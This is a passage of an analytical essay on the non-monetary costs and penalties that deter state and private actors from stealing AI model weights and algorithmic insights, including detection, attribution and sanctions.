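# Non-monetary costs and risks that deter the theft of AI assets

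## What an attacker can lose besides money

The theft of AI assets means taking, without the developer's permission, the things that let someone build or run an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) model. An attacker has to spend money on staff, computers and hacking tools, and also risks losing things that money can replace only slowly or not at all, such as a secret way into a network, a spy inside a company, a hacker's freedom, a firm's access to foreign technology, or a government's agreements with its rivals. An estimate of how likely a theft is has to include these possible losses, because an attacker who could break in may still decide that the prize is not worth them.

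### Assets and attackers

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains that a thief would want them because they hold the result of the computing, data and methods that went into the model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use a stolen copy, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model, which is cheap compared with training, and the model's architecture (its structure before training begins), which an expert might infer from the weights. But the weights of a leading model run to terabytes, so its developer has some chance of noticing the copy as it leaves.

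Algorithmic insights are the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, including network designs, training recipes, methods for improving a model after its main training, and ways of running it more cheaply. They are spread across source code, documents, messages and researchers' heads. Some fill tens of thousands of lines of code, while others are short enough to explain in a casual conversation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's earlier framework to cover them.

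The value of stolen weights or insights also depends on who takes them. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, while a stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided that the thief has the computing power, data and engineers to use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who had stolen the method before its publication would not have gained a model to run, but could have made any language model of their own far more usable. A thief without the means to train models might still sell the secret to someone who has them.

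Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can copy some of the other model's capabilities without taking its weights or code. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) describes a disclosure by the American developer Anthropic that three Chinese laboratories used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Whether outputs gathered this way count as trade secrets is an open legal question. American officials have nonetheless threatened distillers with the same sanctions and trade restrictions that they can use against thieves.

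RAND set out five grades of attackers' operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each describing an operation by its people, time and budget. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used the same grades.

| Grade | People and time | Budget | Typical actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited professional skill, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
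| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorists; also insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, for a year, with state support | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

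The grade applies to the operation, not the organisation behind it. A capable criminal group that sends out untargeted attacks is running an OC2 operation, and the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Insiders are hard to place on the scale because an employee who copies files has little money and perhaps no hacking skill, but already has the access that an outside team would spend months trying to get. RAND put insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate.

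These grades measure what an attacker can spend, not what the attacker could lose. But when RAND asked experts how feasible each method of attack was for each grade, it told them to give a single estimate that the weakness exists, that the attacker can exploit it, and that the attacker is willing to go ahead given the costs and risks. A low score can therefore mean that the attacker is unable or unwilling, and the score doesn't show which. The rest of this section is about willingness.

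### Operational losses and penalties

Attackers can lose, or "burn", their means of attack by using it. Hackers enter networks with exploits, which are working methods of using a software flaw to gain access. The most prized exploits rely on zero-days, flaws that the vendor does not yet know about and has not fixed. Every use gives a defender a chance to find the exploit and report the flaw, and once the vendor releases a fix, the exploit fails against every customer who installs the fix. Attackers can burn a foothold in a network in much the same way, or a human source whose copying of files draws attention.

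An attacker can suffer these losses without being identified. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the Harvard political scientist Joseph Nye argued that a victim can do real harm to an anonymous attacker by publishing the attacker's code so that vendors can fix the flaws it exploits, especially if the code contained expensive zero-days. He likened this to disarming the attacker by force.

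When a tool is exposed, the agency or criminal group that owns it bears the loss, which can be much larger than the tool's price. RAND warned against estimating a state's costs from the market price of one exploit, because states build capabilities once and use them many times, so each additional attack adds little expense. This reuse is a reason to think theft is cheap for a state, but it also makes exposure more damaging, because the agency loses all the later operations that would have used the tool. When a human source is exposed, the agency loses a supply of secrets, and the source may lose a career and go to prison.

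Penalties differ from operational losses in that they require attribution, which means establishing who carried out or ordered the theft. They fall on different parties:

- **Prison** falls on a person, such as the hacker, the go-between or the employee who took the files, and only if the police can reach that person. Just Security rates American indictments of people in China as hard to enforce.
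- **Sanctions** can fall on a person or a company. Just Security proposes a programme under US emergency-powers law that could block dealings with executives, researchers and engineers who took part in distillation, as well as with the operators of the proxy services that supplied the accounts.
- **Trade restrictions** fall on companies. The US Commerce Department keeps an Entity List of foreign parties to whom exports of US technology need a licence. To add a firm, officials need only "reasonable cause to believe", on specific facts, that it has acted against American security or foreign policy interests.
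- **Expulsions** fall on intelligence officers working under diplomatic cover, on the agency that posted them, and on the embassy that loses staff.
- **Broken agreements** cost the state, which forfeits whatever the other side promised in return and will find its next promise harder to sell.

In July 2026, after a White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of large-scale covert distillation, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table", according to the legal site Lawfare. Those measures would penalize the company and perhaps its staff. That makes sense if the company made the decision, but less sense if a ministry or an intelligence service did, because a penalty can deter only someone who considers it when deciding. For example, an intelligence chief who sends a contractor to steal weights does not go to prison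 when the contractor is arrested on holiday abroad, and the diplomats sent home in response work for another ministry.

Relatedly, Nye observes that different parts of a government can see the same action and its costs very differently. Iran's Revolutionary Guards and its foreign ministry, for example, may disagree about what risk is acceptable. He also describes a case from 2009, when the Chinese military wanted Beijing to respond to American arms sales to Taiwan by selling some of the country's dollar reserves. The central bank, which would have borne the cost, objected that the sale would be expensive for China, and the government sided with the bank. If the military had been able to act alone, those costs would have carried less weight. Deterring the theft of AI assets therefore depends a lot on whether the foreign ministry, the trade ministry or the exporting firms hear of an operation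 before it starts, which secrecy makes less likely.

Private thieves are simpler in this respect. An employee who takes files to start a company decides alone and goes to prison alone.

### Deterrence by punishment and by denial

Nye defines deterrence as dissuading someone from an act by making them believe it will cost them more than they expect to gain. The two classical methods are punishment and denial. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm after the act, such as a prison sentence or a place on the Entity List. Deterrence by denial makes the act unlikely to succeed, for instance by keeping weights on isolated machines that can send out data only slowly. Unlike a threat of sanctions, denial works even if nobody ever identifies the attacker.

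Operational losses do not fit neatly under either punishment or denial. Nye treats the publication of an attacker's code as punishment, and it does hurt the attacker after the fact. But it does not require identifying the attacker, and it results from the same monitoring that a defender pays for to stop attacks. A company that gets better at finding intruders will both block more of them and expose more of their tools.

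Nye adds two more means of dissuasion, entanglement and norms, which some theorists would not call deterrence. Entanglement means that the two sides depend on each other, so a successful attack also harms the attacker. Norms discourage attackers by making them fear for their reputation. Nye also warns against using nuclear deterrence as the model, because it aims at total prevention and a single failure would be a catastrophe. Deterring hackers is more like deterring burglars. Some thefts will happen whatever the penalty, but a policy can be worth having if it reduces their number.

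### A rule for the attacker's decision

The economist Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility of doing so exceeds the utility of spending the same time and resources on something else. On this view criminals need not have unusual motives, only different benefits and costs. A version for AI theft is that the attacker proceeds if

pV > m + u + qS

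where p is the chance of success, V the asset's value to the attacker, m the money spent, u the expected operational loss, q the chance that someone detects the attacker and names them, and S the total of the penalties that would follow. The left side is what the attacker can expect to gain and the right side what the attacker can expect to lose. Denial works mainly by lowering p, though good defences also raise m by using up the attacker's time. Punishment works through q and S. Entanglement reduces V, since damage to the attacker's own interests has to come off the value of success.

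Here is an example, with numbers invented purely for illustration. A state agency considers stealing the weights of a leading model.

- The chance of success, p, is 0.3, and the weights are worth V = $1,000 million to the agency.
- The operation costs m = $20 million, which puts it between OC4 and OC5.
- The expected operational loss, u, is $30 million. That would be right if, say, the operation relied on exploits with $60 million of future use left in them and had an even chance of burning them all.
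- The chance of being detected and named, q, is 0.25, and the penalties, S, come to $200 million.

The expected gain is 0.3 × $1,000 million = $300 million. The expected costs are $20 million + $30 million + (0.25 × $200 million) = $100 million, so the agency goes ahead.

To find the penalty at which it would stop, set the two sides equal and solve for S:

S = (pV − m − u) / q = ($300 million − $20 million − $30 million) / 0.25 = $1,000 million

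So the penalties would have to be five times as large. Even if the victim were certain to name the agency (q = 1), the costs would be $250 million, still less than the $300 million gain, so better detection would not be enough without larger penalties. Defenders could get the same result as fivefold penalties by reducing the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.1, or by raising the expected operational loss from $30 million to $230 million. These figures are not evidence about real attackers, but they show how much one term may have to change to make up for the others.

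S has to be the penalty as the decision-maker feels it. If the official who gives the order counts only a fifth of the harm that falls on contractors, companies and other ministries, penalties must do $5,000 million of harm to them to feel like $1,000 million to that official. Governments that impose penalties usually see the full harm, so they may overrate the effect.

Another limit of the rule is that every term in it is the attacker's estimate, which may be wrong. Nye notes that an attacking government cannot know how good its victim's forensics are, so it has to guess q. It also has to guess V, which should count only what theft adds over the next-best way of getting the capability. An attacker who could get most of the capability by distillation has less to gain from stealing the weights.

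The rule also treats a small chance of a severe penalty as equal to a large chance of a mild one, so long as the probability multiplied by the loss is the same. In the example, a 5 per cent chance of losing $1,000 million counts the same as a 25 per cent chance of losing $200 million. Becker reports that people with experience of the courts commonly believe that changing the probability of conviction affects the number of offences more than changing the punishment does. If intelligence officers and hackers are like other offenders in this respect, the rule overstates how much an unlikely but severe penalty deters them.

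Some losses cannot be priced. An agency can estimate the cost of replacing an exploit, but it cannot credibly put a dollar figure on ten years in prison or on a source's execution by a hostile government, and two officials could reasonably value a broken treaty very differently. Officials also may not weigh losses against gains. A service with standing orders to collect whatever it can on foreign AI may never ask whether another operation is worth the risk, and an officer whose promotion depends on results has reason to focus more on pV than on the possible losses.

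## The main views on whether these losses deter theft

Most of the debate about deterring state-backed theft goes back to two events. In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five officers of China's People's Liberation Army with hacking American companies. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property to give its companies an advantage. Maurer and Hinck (2019) described two camps on whether charging foreign hackers deters anyone. Two other positions matter for AI. One is that penalties should fall on the companies that profit from the theft, and the other is that ordinary penalties won't deter thieves if the prize is valuable enough.

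### Threats can change a great power's conduct

Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, defended the 2015 pledge within days, while China specialists and security professionals were scoffing at it. In *Even if flawed, cybertheft deal with China a win for Obama* (The Christian Science Monitor), he argued that "less but not zero" theft would still be a win. He also thought the pledge would help the United States if China broke it, because Xi had given his word publicly and in person and would have less room to manoeuvre if Washington imposed sanctions for later thefts. Healey wanted American officials to prepare by declassifying evidence, using it to answer every Chinese denial, and demanding that Beijing arrest the hackers they named.

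By June 2016 Healey thought the pressure had worked. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese cyberespionage is down. That's a win for Obama's diplomacy*, he cited a report by the security firm FireEye that intrusions by Chinese-linked groups had fallen by more than 90 per cent. The fall began after the 2014 charges and steepened in July 2015, just after the Obama administration had completed its legal authority for sanctions. He conceded that the remaining hackers were more skilled and more likely to get in unnoticed, but he expected a small professional force to be easier for Xi to control and for American officials to target. He did not think a promise alone was enough, and said in eWeek's *U.S.-China Cyber-security Agreement Lacks Teeth, Has Holes* that hacking would continue without a framework for punishing the countries responsible.

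Justice Department officials defended the charges even when they could not arrest the hackers. According to E&E News, Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein wanted the detail in the indictments to show foreign hackers that "we can catch you". His colleague Adam Hickey argued, according to CyberScoop's *DOJ official*, that charges had helped the United States impose sanctions and join allies in calling out state-sponsored hacking, neither of which requires an arrest.

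John Carlin, who helped bring the 2014 case as head of the department's National Security Division, described another cost in WJCT's *Charges Against Chinese Hackers Are Now Common. Why Don’t They Deter Cyberattacks?*. Foreign governments and companies find the facts in an indictment credible. A company that reads how Chinese firms steal from their partners may decide against a joint venture. If enough companies did, China would lose business without any government imposing a penalty. But Carlin said indictments had to be part of a larger strategy that included sanctions.

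Nye is more cautious about what the pressure achieved. He notes that China first reacted to the 2014 charges by boycotting a joint committee on cyber issues. He thinks the public shaming, together with a threat of sanctions in summer 2015, then led China to accept the distinction between spying for companies and other spying, which it had previously rejected. He is confident that China's stated policy changed, but says only that its behaviour "perhaps" did.

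For Nye, punishment is one of four means of dissuasion, and they work on different attackers:

| Means | Whom it can influence | Must the victim identify the attacker? |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | States, criminals and other private attackers | Usually |
| Denial | Small states and private attackers, but much less the best state teams | No |
| Entanglement | Major states with close economic ties, such as China, but less so North Korea | No |
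| Norms | Major states and some private groups, but less so rogue states | To some degree |

Entanglement could restrain even a state that expects no retaliation. Nye argues that China would hurt itself by badly damaging the American economy or the internet, because the Chinese Communist Party's legitimacy depends on economic growth, which increasingly depends on the internet. But he says precise attacks on minor economic targets may not hurt the attacker much. Copying a model's weights is more like those attacks than like an attack on a power grid, because the developer still has the model and the economy keeps running. So entanglement probably restrains AI theft mainly when the victim threatens to cut off trade, which is a form of punishment.

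Norms against hacking also leave out some kinds of AI theft. Nye doubts that governments could ban kinds of malicious code, because the same program can have legitimate uses and a state could quickly rebuild a stockpile it had destroyed. He prefers taboos on attacking certain targets, such as civilian infrastructure in peacetime. But the norm that the United States promoted against espionage covered only spying for commercial advantage, not political or military spying. A government that steals a model for its army could therefore claim to have followed the norm.

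### States can absorb the penalties

Legal scholars Goldsmith and Williams (2018) reached the opposite conclusion about the charges in *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy*. They argue that a charged hacker can no longer travel freely and may be embarrassed in some circles, while China gains secrets worth billions of dollars and a huge store of data on Americans that its intelligence services can use for years. Goldsmith and Williams accept that hackers and their superiors take the charges into account, but do not see how such small losses could change national policy.

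They also offer a different explanation for the fall in Chinese hacking, which Healey credited to diplomacy. Chinese hackers had become better at hiding their tracks, and Xi had brought state hacking under central control and cracked down on freelancers. He could have had domestic reasons for both reforms, regardless of US threats.

Goldsmith and Williams go further and argue that charges alone may encourage theft. If the United States announces an enormous loss and then only names the culprits, other governments may conclude that it cannot or will not retaliate. Secret retaliation does not correct this impression, because other governments cannot see it. Charges can also expose how the accuser spies. After the 2014 indictment, Goldsmith pointed out that proving the charges in court would probably reveal a lot about how the United States spies on China.

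They think other measures matter besides defence. They call economic sanctions on the perpetrators and beneficiaries of theft a more forceful tool, and complain that the United States had not used it against China's commercial hacking by the end of 2018. They also admit that the public record cannot show how the charges worked in combination with trade measures or secret operations.

Richard Harknett, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, and Michael Fischerkeller, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, have a more basic objection. In *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017), they argue that deterrence is the wrong strategy for computer networks, however severe the penalties. Harknett explained in Fifth Domain's *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017) that nuclear threats deter because the other side cannot prevent the damage,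 but most other threats are "contestable", meaning their target can find technical or tactical ways to blunt them. A government can contest the threat of arrest, for instance, by keeping its hackers at home.

Successful deterrence also means that no attacks occur, which Harknett thinks is unattainable on networks because everyone is connected to everyone else and each new version of a program or device can introduce weaknesses. A defender can stop an attack today without much reducing the opponent's capacity to attack tomorrow. Fischerkeller (2017), in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, adds that sophisticated attackers hide their identities, so the defender often does not know whom to punish.

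Their alternative is persistent engagement, in which a government operates on networks continuously instead of waiting to retaliate. It looks for its own weaknesses before opponents find them, exploits weaknesses in opponents' systems, and disrupts operations when necessary. Harknett says most of this work is resilience and defence. The argument applies much better to hackers than to employees. An engineer who copies training code onto a personal drive lives within reach of the police, so the structure of the internet does not make the threat of prison less credible.

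Two earlier sources that Nye cites argue more clearly for putting defence first. Martin Libicki, who wrote a 2009 RAND study of cyber deterrence, thought that defence plays a greater role than punishment and should do so. In 2010 William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defence, said that deterrence would have to depend more on denying attackers any benefit than on retaliating. Nye replies that denial is weakest against major intelligence agencies, which can get through most defences with enough time and effort. An AI developer worried about those agencies therefore needs much better defences than most companies have if it relies on defence alone.

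### Penalties should reach whoever profits

The Commission on the Theft of American Intellectual Property, a private group led by former officials and business executives, focused on the companies that use stolen secrets. In its 2013 report, the commission argued that theft continues because it is profitable, and that the United States should make it unprofitable. Its proposals included denying foreign companies access to the American banking system if they repeatedly use or benefit from stolen intellectual property, and blocking imports that contain it.

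The reasoning is that a company usually has more to lose than a military hacker. The hacker may have no American bank account and no plans to visit the United States, while the company may need foreign customers, investors and computer chips. A penalty on the company can also make the stolen secret less valuable, since the company may no longer be able to sell products made with it. And if firms begin refusing stolen material because it is dangerous to hold, agencies have less reason to steal it for them.

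The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) is based on a similar idea, that access to American technology and finance is worth more to a company than what it can take. The law provides for sanctions on foreign persons who steal US trade secrets or benefit from the theft, so a company can be sanctioned even if someone else broke in. US officials first used it in 2026. Treasury Secretary Bessent's threat that July to penalize companies for distillation relied on the same idea.

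Such penalties carry risks for the country that imposes them. Goldsmith and Williams warn that China could retaliate against American companies that depend on its market. They cite a *Washington Post* report that in 2018 Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin blocked sanctions over hacking because he feared upsetting trade talks. Nye observes that some victims also prefer to accept the loss of their secrets as a cost of doing business. If thieves expect this restraint, they will take the threat less seriously.

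This approach has further problems when applied to AI. Investigators may struggle to prove that a company trained its model with a stolen method, whereas customs officers can hold a machine built from stolen drawings. The threat of lost sales also won't deter a military laboratory that doesn't sell its models, although the laboratory may still need foreign chips. So this approach seems best suited to deterring commercial developers with international businesses, and least suited to deterring governments that want AI for their own use.

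### Ordinary penalties may fail when the prize looks decisive

The views described so far mostly concern secrets that make a company richer or a weapon somewhat better. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that advanced AI would be different. He expected AI systems to take over AI research and then quickly surpass human abilities. In his view, a lead of a year or two at that point could give one state an overwhelming military advantage. He therefore expected China to make an all-out effort to steal American developers' weights and algorithmic insights once its leaders understood this.

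If Aschenbrenner is right, a government might accept sanctions, expelled diplomats and the loss of its best exploits to get a model it believes will secure its survival. He recommends security strong enough to resist a full effort by a major state, which he thinks private companies cannot achieve without their government's help. His view is closer to the claim that only defence matters than anything in Goldsmith and Williams.

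In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, Chinese intelligence officers believe that they can steal a leading American developer's weights, but perhaps only once, because the developer will notice and tighten its security. China's leaders therefore debate whether to steal the current model or wait for a better one. They wait, and then steal its successor. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but too late to recover what it has lost. The scenario is fiction, so it is not evidence about what Chinese leaders would do, but it illustrates how an operational loss, in this case the prospect of losing access, can delay a theft without preventing it.

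Both works depend on a forecast about AI and on the attacking state's leaders believing it. A government that expects AI to be only a profitable industry would weigh the penalties for stealing it as it does those for stealing other trade secrets, even if the forecast later proved correct.

### Where the views are compatible

Many of these claims are about different terms in the attacker's decision, and all of them could be right about different thefts. An attacker following the rule in the previous section proceeds if pV > m + u + qS. Healey and the prosecutors think the chance of being named, q, and the penalties, S, can together be large enough to matter. Goldsmith and Williams reply that S was tiny compared with V, the value of the stolen material, and Fischerkeller thinks q is often low. The Commission wanted to raise S for companies and lower V by shutting stolen products out of the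 market. Aschenbrenner expects V to become so large that only a very low p, the chance of success, will stop the attacker.

The practical advice overlaps too. Healey, Carlin, and Goldsmith and Williams all wanted sanctions behind the charges, and they disagree mainly about how much charges achieve without sanctions. Harknett offers persistent engagement as a replacement for deterrence, but The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace* argues that it can also support deterrence, because disrupting attackers' operations raises their costs. A government could charge the hackers, sanction the company that received the files, disrupt the next operation and help developers protect their weights in the same year.

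Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success. Healey was content with less theft, whereas Goldsmith and Williams pointed out that the pledge required state-sponsored commercial theft to stop. Healey's standard makes sense for ordinary trade secrets, because a company that loses five designs instead of fifty is much better off. It makes less sense for the weights of a single leading model, because a thief who makes two attempts instead of ten still gets the model if one succeeds.

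### Where the views conflict

Scholars disagree about how often victims can name thieves. Fischerkeller stresses that skilled attackers hide well. Nye replies that identification is a matter of degree and that security companies now identify attackers too, not just governments. *Persistent Enforcement* (2020) counted 23 sets of US charges that followed an earlier case, against people from China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Syria. These charges show that governments can name state-linked hackers repeatedly, but not how likely a thief is to be named, because nobody knows how many thefts went unnoticed.

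The views also conflict on whether operational losses restrain attackers. Harknett says defenders "can't attrite" attackers' capacity, meaning they can't wear it down. Nye's point about publishing an attacker's code suggests that they sometimes can. These claims may fit different cases. A large agency could replace one exploit among many and keep hacking at the same rate, yet have no replacement for the only employee it had recruited inside a particular AI developer. For AI theft, it therefore matters how hard the specific means of access is to replace, not only how large the agency's total capacity is.

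It is harder to tell whether pledges and penalties changed behaviour, because a fall in detected hacking could mean fewer thefts or better hiding. James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, told Mitchell (2018), in *CSIS' Lewis*, that most people thought the 2015 pledge was holding. Less than six months later, Goldsmith and Williams called the policy behind it a failure. In The Hill's *China’s anti-hacking pledge put to the test*, Lewis had earlier suggested a better test, which was to see whether competing products made from stolen secrets disappeared. This would cover thefts that investigators missed, but it would work slowly and be difficult to apply to AI, where a rival may reach the same method independently or by distillation.

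Finally, views differ on whether threats of retaliation can grow as fast as the value of the stolen assets. Nye notes that the United States reserves the right to answer a cyberattack with economic or military force, and he quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay's view that "deterrence works where it is needed most". In Nye's Cold War comparison, the Soviet Union never tried to seize West Berlin, where American troops were stationed, but the remote possibility of nuclear retaliation did not stop it from invading Afghanistan, where the United States had less at stake. On this reasoning, a threat over stolen weights could become more believable as the weights became more important, because a victim that expected to lose a decisive advantage would have more reason to carry out a severe threat.

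Aschenbrenner's argument implies that the attacker would also become more willing to take risks, and a severe threat could make it even more willing. Nye attributes Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor partly to an American embargo, which made Japanese leaders fear that their country would be strangled if they did not take a risk. A state that already expects to lose access to chips and advanced models may see theft the same way, and threatening to cut it off further would then give it another reason to steal.

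## The chance of being detected and named

In the rule for the attacker's decision, q is the chance that the attacker suffers the penalties in S, which range from prison to sanctions. It multiplies every penalty, so if q halves, each one deters half as much. So far, q has meant the chance that someone detects and names the attacker, on the assumption that the penalties then follow. Often they don't, so q must include a third step, the chance that a named attacker is penalized.

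### Three steps to a penalty

For a thief to suffer a penalty:

1. Someone has to notice the theft.
2. The victim, a security company or a government has to identify the thief.
3. Someone with the power to impose a penalty has to use it.

The chance of all three is the product of the chance of each, given that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose the chances are 50 per cent, 50 per cent and 40 per cent. Then q is only 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. In the earlier invented example, q was 0.25 and penalties of $1,000 million were needed to deter the agency. With q at 0.1, the penalties would have to be $2,500 million.

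The product cannot exceed its smallest factor. If a developer has only a 10 per cent chance of noticing that its weights were stolen, q is 10 per cent even with perfect forensics and guaranteed sanctions.

Averages can also mislead, because a thief who is good at avoiding notice is probably good at hiding their identity too. For example, half of all thieves might be careless, with a 90 per cent chance of being noticed and, if noticed, a 90 per cent chance of being identified. The other half might be careful and face a 10 per cent chance at each step. Victims would then name 81 per cent of the careless thieves and 1 per cent of the careful ones, or 41 per cent overall. A careful thief who relied on the overall figure would greatly overestimate the risk, but the best state teams presumably know they are in the careful group.

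### Whether the developer notices

A developer whose model weights are copied still has the weights, and its service runs as before. The only signs of the theft are traces of the intruder and of the data leaving.

The size of the files helps the developer detect theft, but only on systems it monitors. RAND lists finding an additional, less secure copy of the sensitive data as one method of attack. It also reports that most "advanced persistent threats", the industry's name for skilled intruders who settle into a network, stay there for years before anyone discovers them. A model's architecture is much smaller than its weights, and an engineer can memorize it, along with many algorithmic insights. Theft by this route may create no unusual traffic to notice.

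Using the stolen model may not reveal the theft either, because the thief can run it on their own computers, where the developer keeps no records. Distillation, by contrast, has to go through the victim's own service. AI policy researcher Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported detecting it. Because distillation is much easier to detect than weight theft, the large number of known distillation campaigns doesn't show that it is more common.

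Intelligence agencies can sometimes warn a company about a theft it has missed. But former officials told the House Intelligence Committee in July 2026 that American agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology, according to Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026). The officials wanted the agencies to put more resources into protecting AI companies.

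### Identifying the thief

Investigators compare the attackers' tools and servers with those from earlier operations, ask other companies for records of the services the attackers used, and look for mistakes the attackers made. Intelligence agencies may also have informants or intercepted messages.

Hackers can reveal a lot by mistake. SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026) reports that in June 2026 researchers at the security firm Hunt.io found 13 servers in Hong Kong that held victims' source code, scripts for attacking those victims, and logs of the hackers' activity. NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say* reports that researchers found a public shared drive with thousands of screenshots from a Chinese startup of about ten people that made hacking tools to sell.

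The startup also shows why identification can stop halfway. At least four separate hacking groups bought its software, so a victim who found it on their network would not know which customer had broken in. One group's activity overlapped with operations by Mustang Panda, which the US Justice Department says the Chinese government backs. To blame Beijing for a particular theft, an investigator would have to trace the tool to the customer and the customer to whoever gave the order, and might lack the evidence for one or both steps.

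The amount of evidence needed depends on the penalty. Prosecutors need proof that would convince a jury, while officials can put a company on the Entity List on much weaker evidence. So the same investigation could make a trade restriction likely but leave a conviction almost impossible.

### Cases that never become public

A government that names a thief may have to reveal how it knows. Suppose an American agency learns who stole a model because it can read the email of the officers who planned the theft. If the US government publishes enough detail to be believed, those officers will look for the leak, and the agency may lose a source that would have warned it about the next theft. Goldsmith warned of this risk after the 2014 charges.

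The need to protect secret sources is probably a bigger obstacle to naming skilled thieves than careless ones. If a group leaves almost nothing behind, secret intelligence may be the only evidence against it. A security company can publish logs that a careless group left on an open server, and doing so endangers no spy. Governments can also stay silent for other reasons, such as to keep watching an intruder they have found or to protect trade talks.

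Developers may also prefer to keep a theft secret, since the news could alarm customers and investors. On 30 April, Senator Banks's office (2026) announced letters asking nine AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, whether they could prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models and whether they had policies for notifying the government if they detected a threat. A company without such a policy could detect a theft and never report it.

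For its 2024 study of model weights, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including six government national security staff who specialised in information security. Many of the national security experts said that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. RAND concluded that an analysis based only on detected operations would underestimate how often advanced attacks happen.

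The experts gave no percentage. If, for example, nine in ten such attacks stay secret, five public cases would mean that insiders know of 50, and there may be others that nobody has noticed. The public cases are also unrepresentative, since they leave out the thieves who hid best and those whom governments chose not to name.

This finding is a problem for counting thefts, but its implications for q are less clear. If the experts knew about an attack, someone had probably detected it and perhaps identified the attacker. A government can respond to some of these attacks privately, for example by disrupting the attacker's next operation, so the share of attacks that become public may understate the attacker's risk of facing some response. That share is a better guide to the risk of indictments and sanctions, which governments normally announce.

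### Whether anyone acts

Even a public accusation may not lead to a penalty. Fox Business' *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models* reported that the accusation against Moonshot came with only a suggestion of sanctions.

Penalties can also come very late. *Dark models* (Kang Lee, 2026) describes a group of Chinese hacking contractors that the FBI calls QTFY. The group worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included China's Ministry of State Security and the Chinese army. The group began operating in May 2018, and its intrusions in September 2024 reached US Department of Energy laboratories and the National Institutes of Health. In August 2026 the Justice Department seized the internet domains behind the group's scanning platform and the relay that carried its traffic.

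The seizure hurt QTFY, but it came more than eight years after the group started. A similar delay would matter a lot in AI, because newer models quickly overtake old ones. If a company stole weights in 2026 and faced sanctions in 2034, it would have had all the benefit of the theft years earlier, and the official who approved the operation might have retired.

Victims may also get used to being attacked. Taiwan's government networks faced 2.63 million intrusion attempts a day in 2025. When Lee visited in July 2026, officials and chipmakers kept mentioning a similar figure for the previous year, but without real alarm, and he saw no rapid government response. Most of those attempts are presumably trivial, but the government can't retaliate for each one, and it may not distinguish a serious theft from the rest.

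This third step is difficult to quantify. The public record of US charges against state-linked hackers doesn't show how often prosecutors choose not to bring charges. To find that out, a researcher would need a list of every thief whom governments had identified, including in secret, and what happened to each one. Without such a list, the evidence is mainly expert judgement. Ferren, Segal and Doshi, in *The Cyber Gap*, a September 2026 report for the Council on Foreign Relations, judge that the United States lacks a credible deterrent to Chinese hacking and should impose more consequences for it.

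### Known thefts of model weights

In 2024 RAND knew of one irreversible leak, and arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time. RAND cited news reports about models from Meta and the French developer Mistral. Both leaks came to light because copies appeared online, but a spy service that wanted a model for itself would have no reason to post it.

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to gain illegal access to their model weights, and for details of their defences. He warned that one theft could wipe out the American lead in AI. Alexandra Alper of Reuters wrote that few cases of malicious actors stealing model weights were known (*Un responsable démocrate de premier plan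 demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of her story). The companies did not immediately respond to her, and no replies to Khanna appear to be public.

There may be few known cases because attackers have rarely tried, have failed, or have succeeded without anyone noticing. A complete lack of interest seems unlikely, since Google reported in September 2026 that Chinese hackers were targeting proprietary AI research and models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations*. Khanna's request covers failed attempts as well as thefts, so full answers would help to show whether attackers have rarely tried or have tried and failed. They would help less with undetected thefts, because a developer can report only what it has noticed.

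### How AI agents change the odds

Lee, who helps run the Institute for Security and Technology's work on Asian geopolitics and technology, argues that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. One of his main examples is an attack on Taiwan's government in July 2026. Over four days, a tool running up to eight AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision) mapped 21 government systems, took over at least 85 accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream, the Israeli firm that described the attack, could not determine which AI model the attackers had used.

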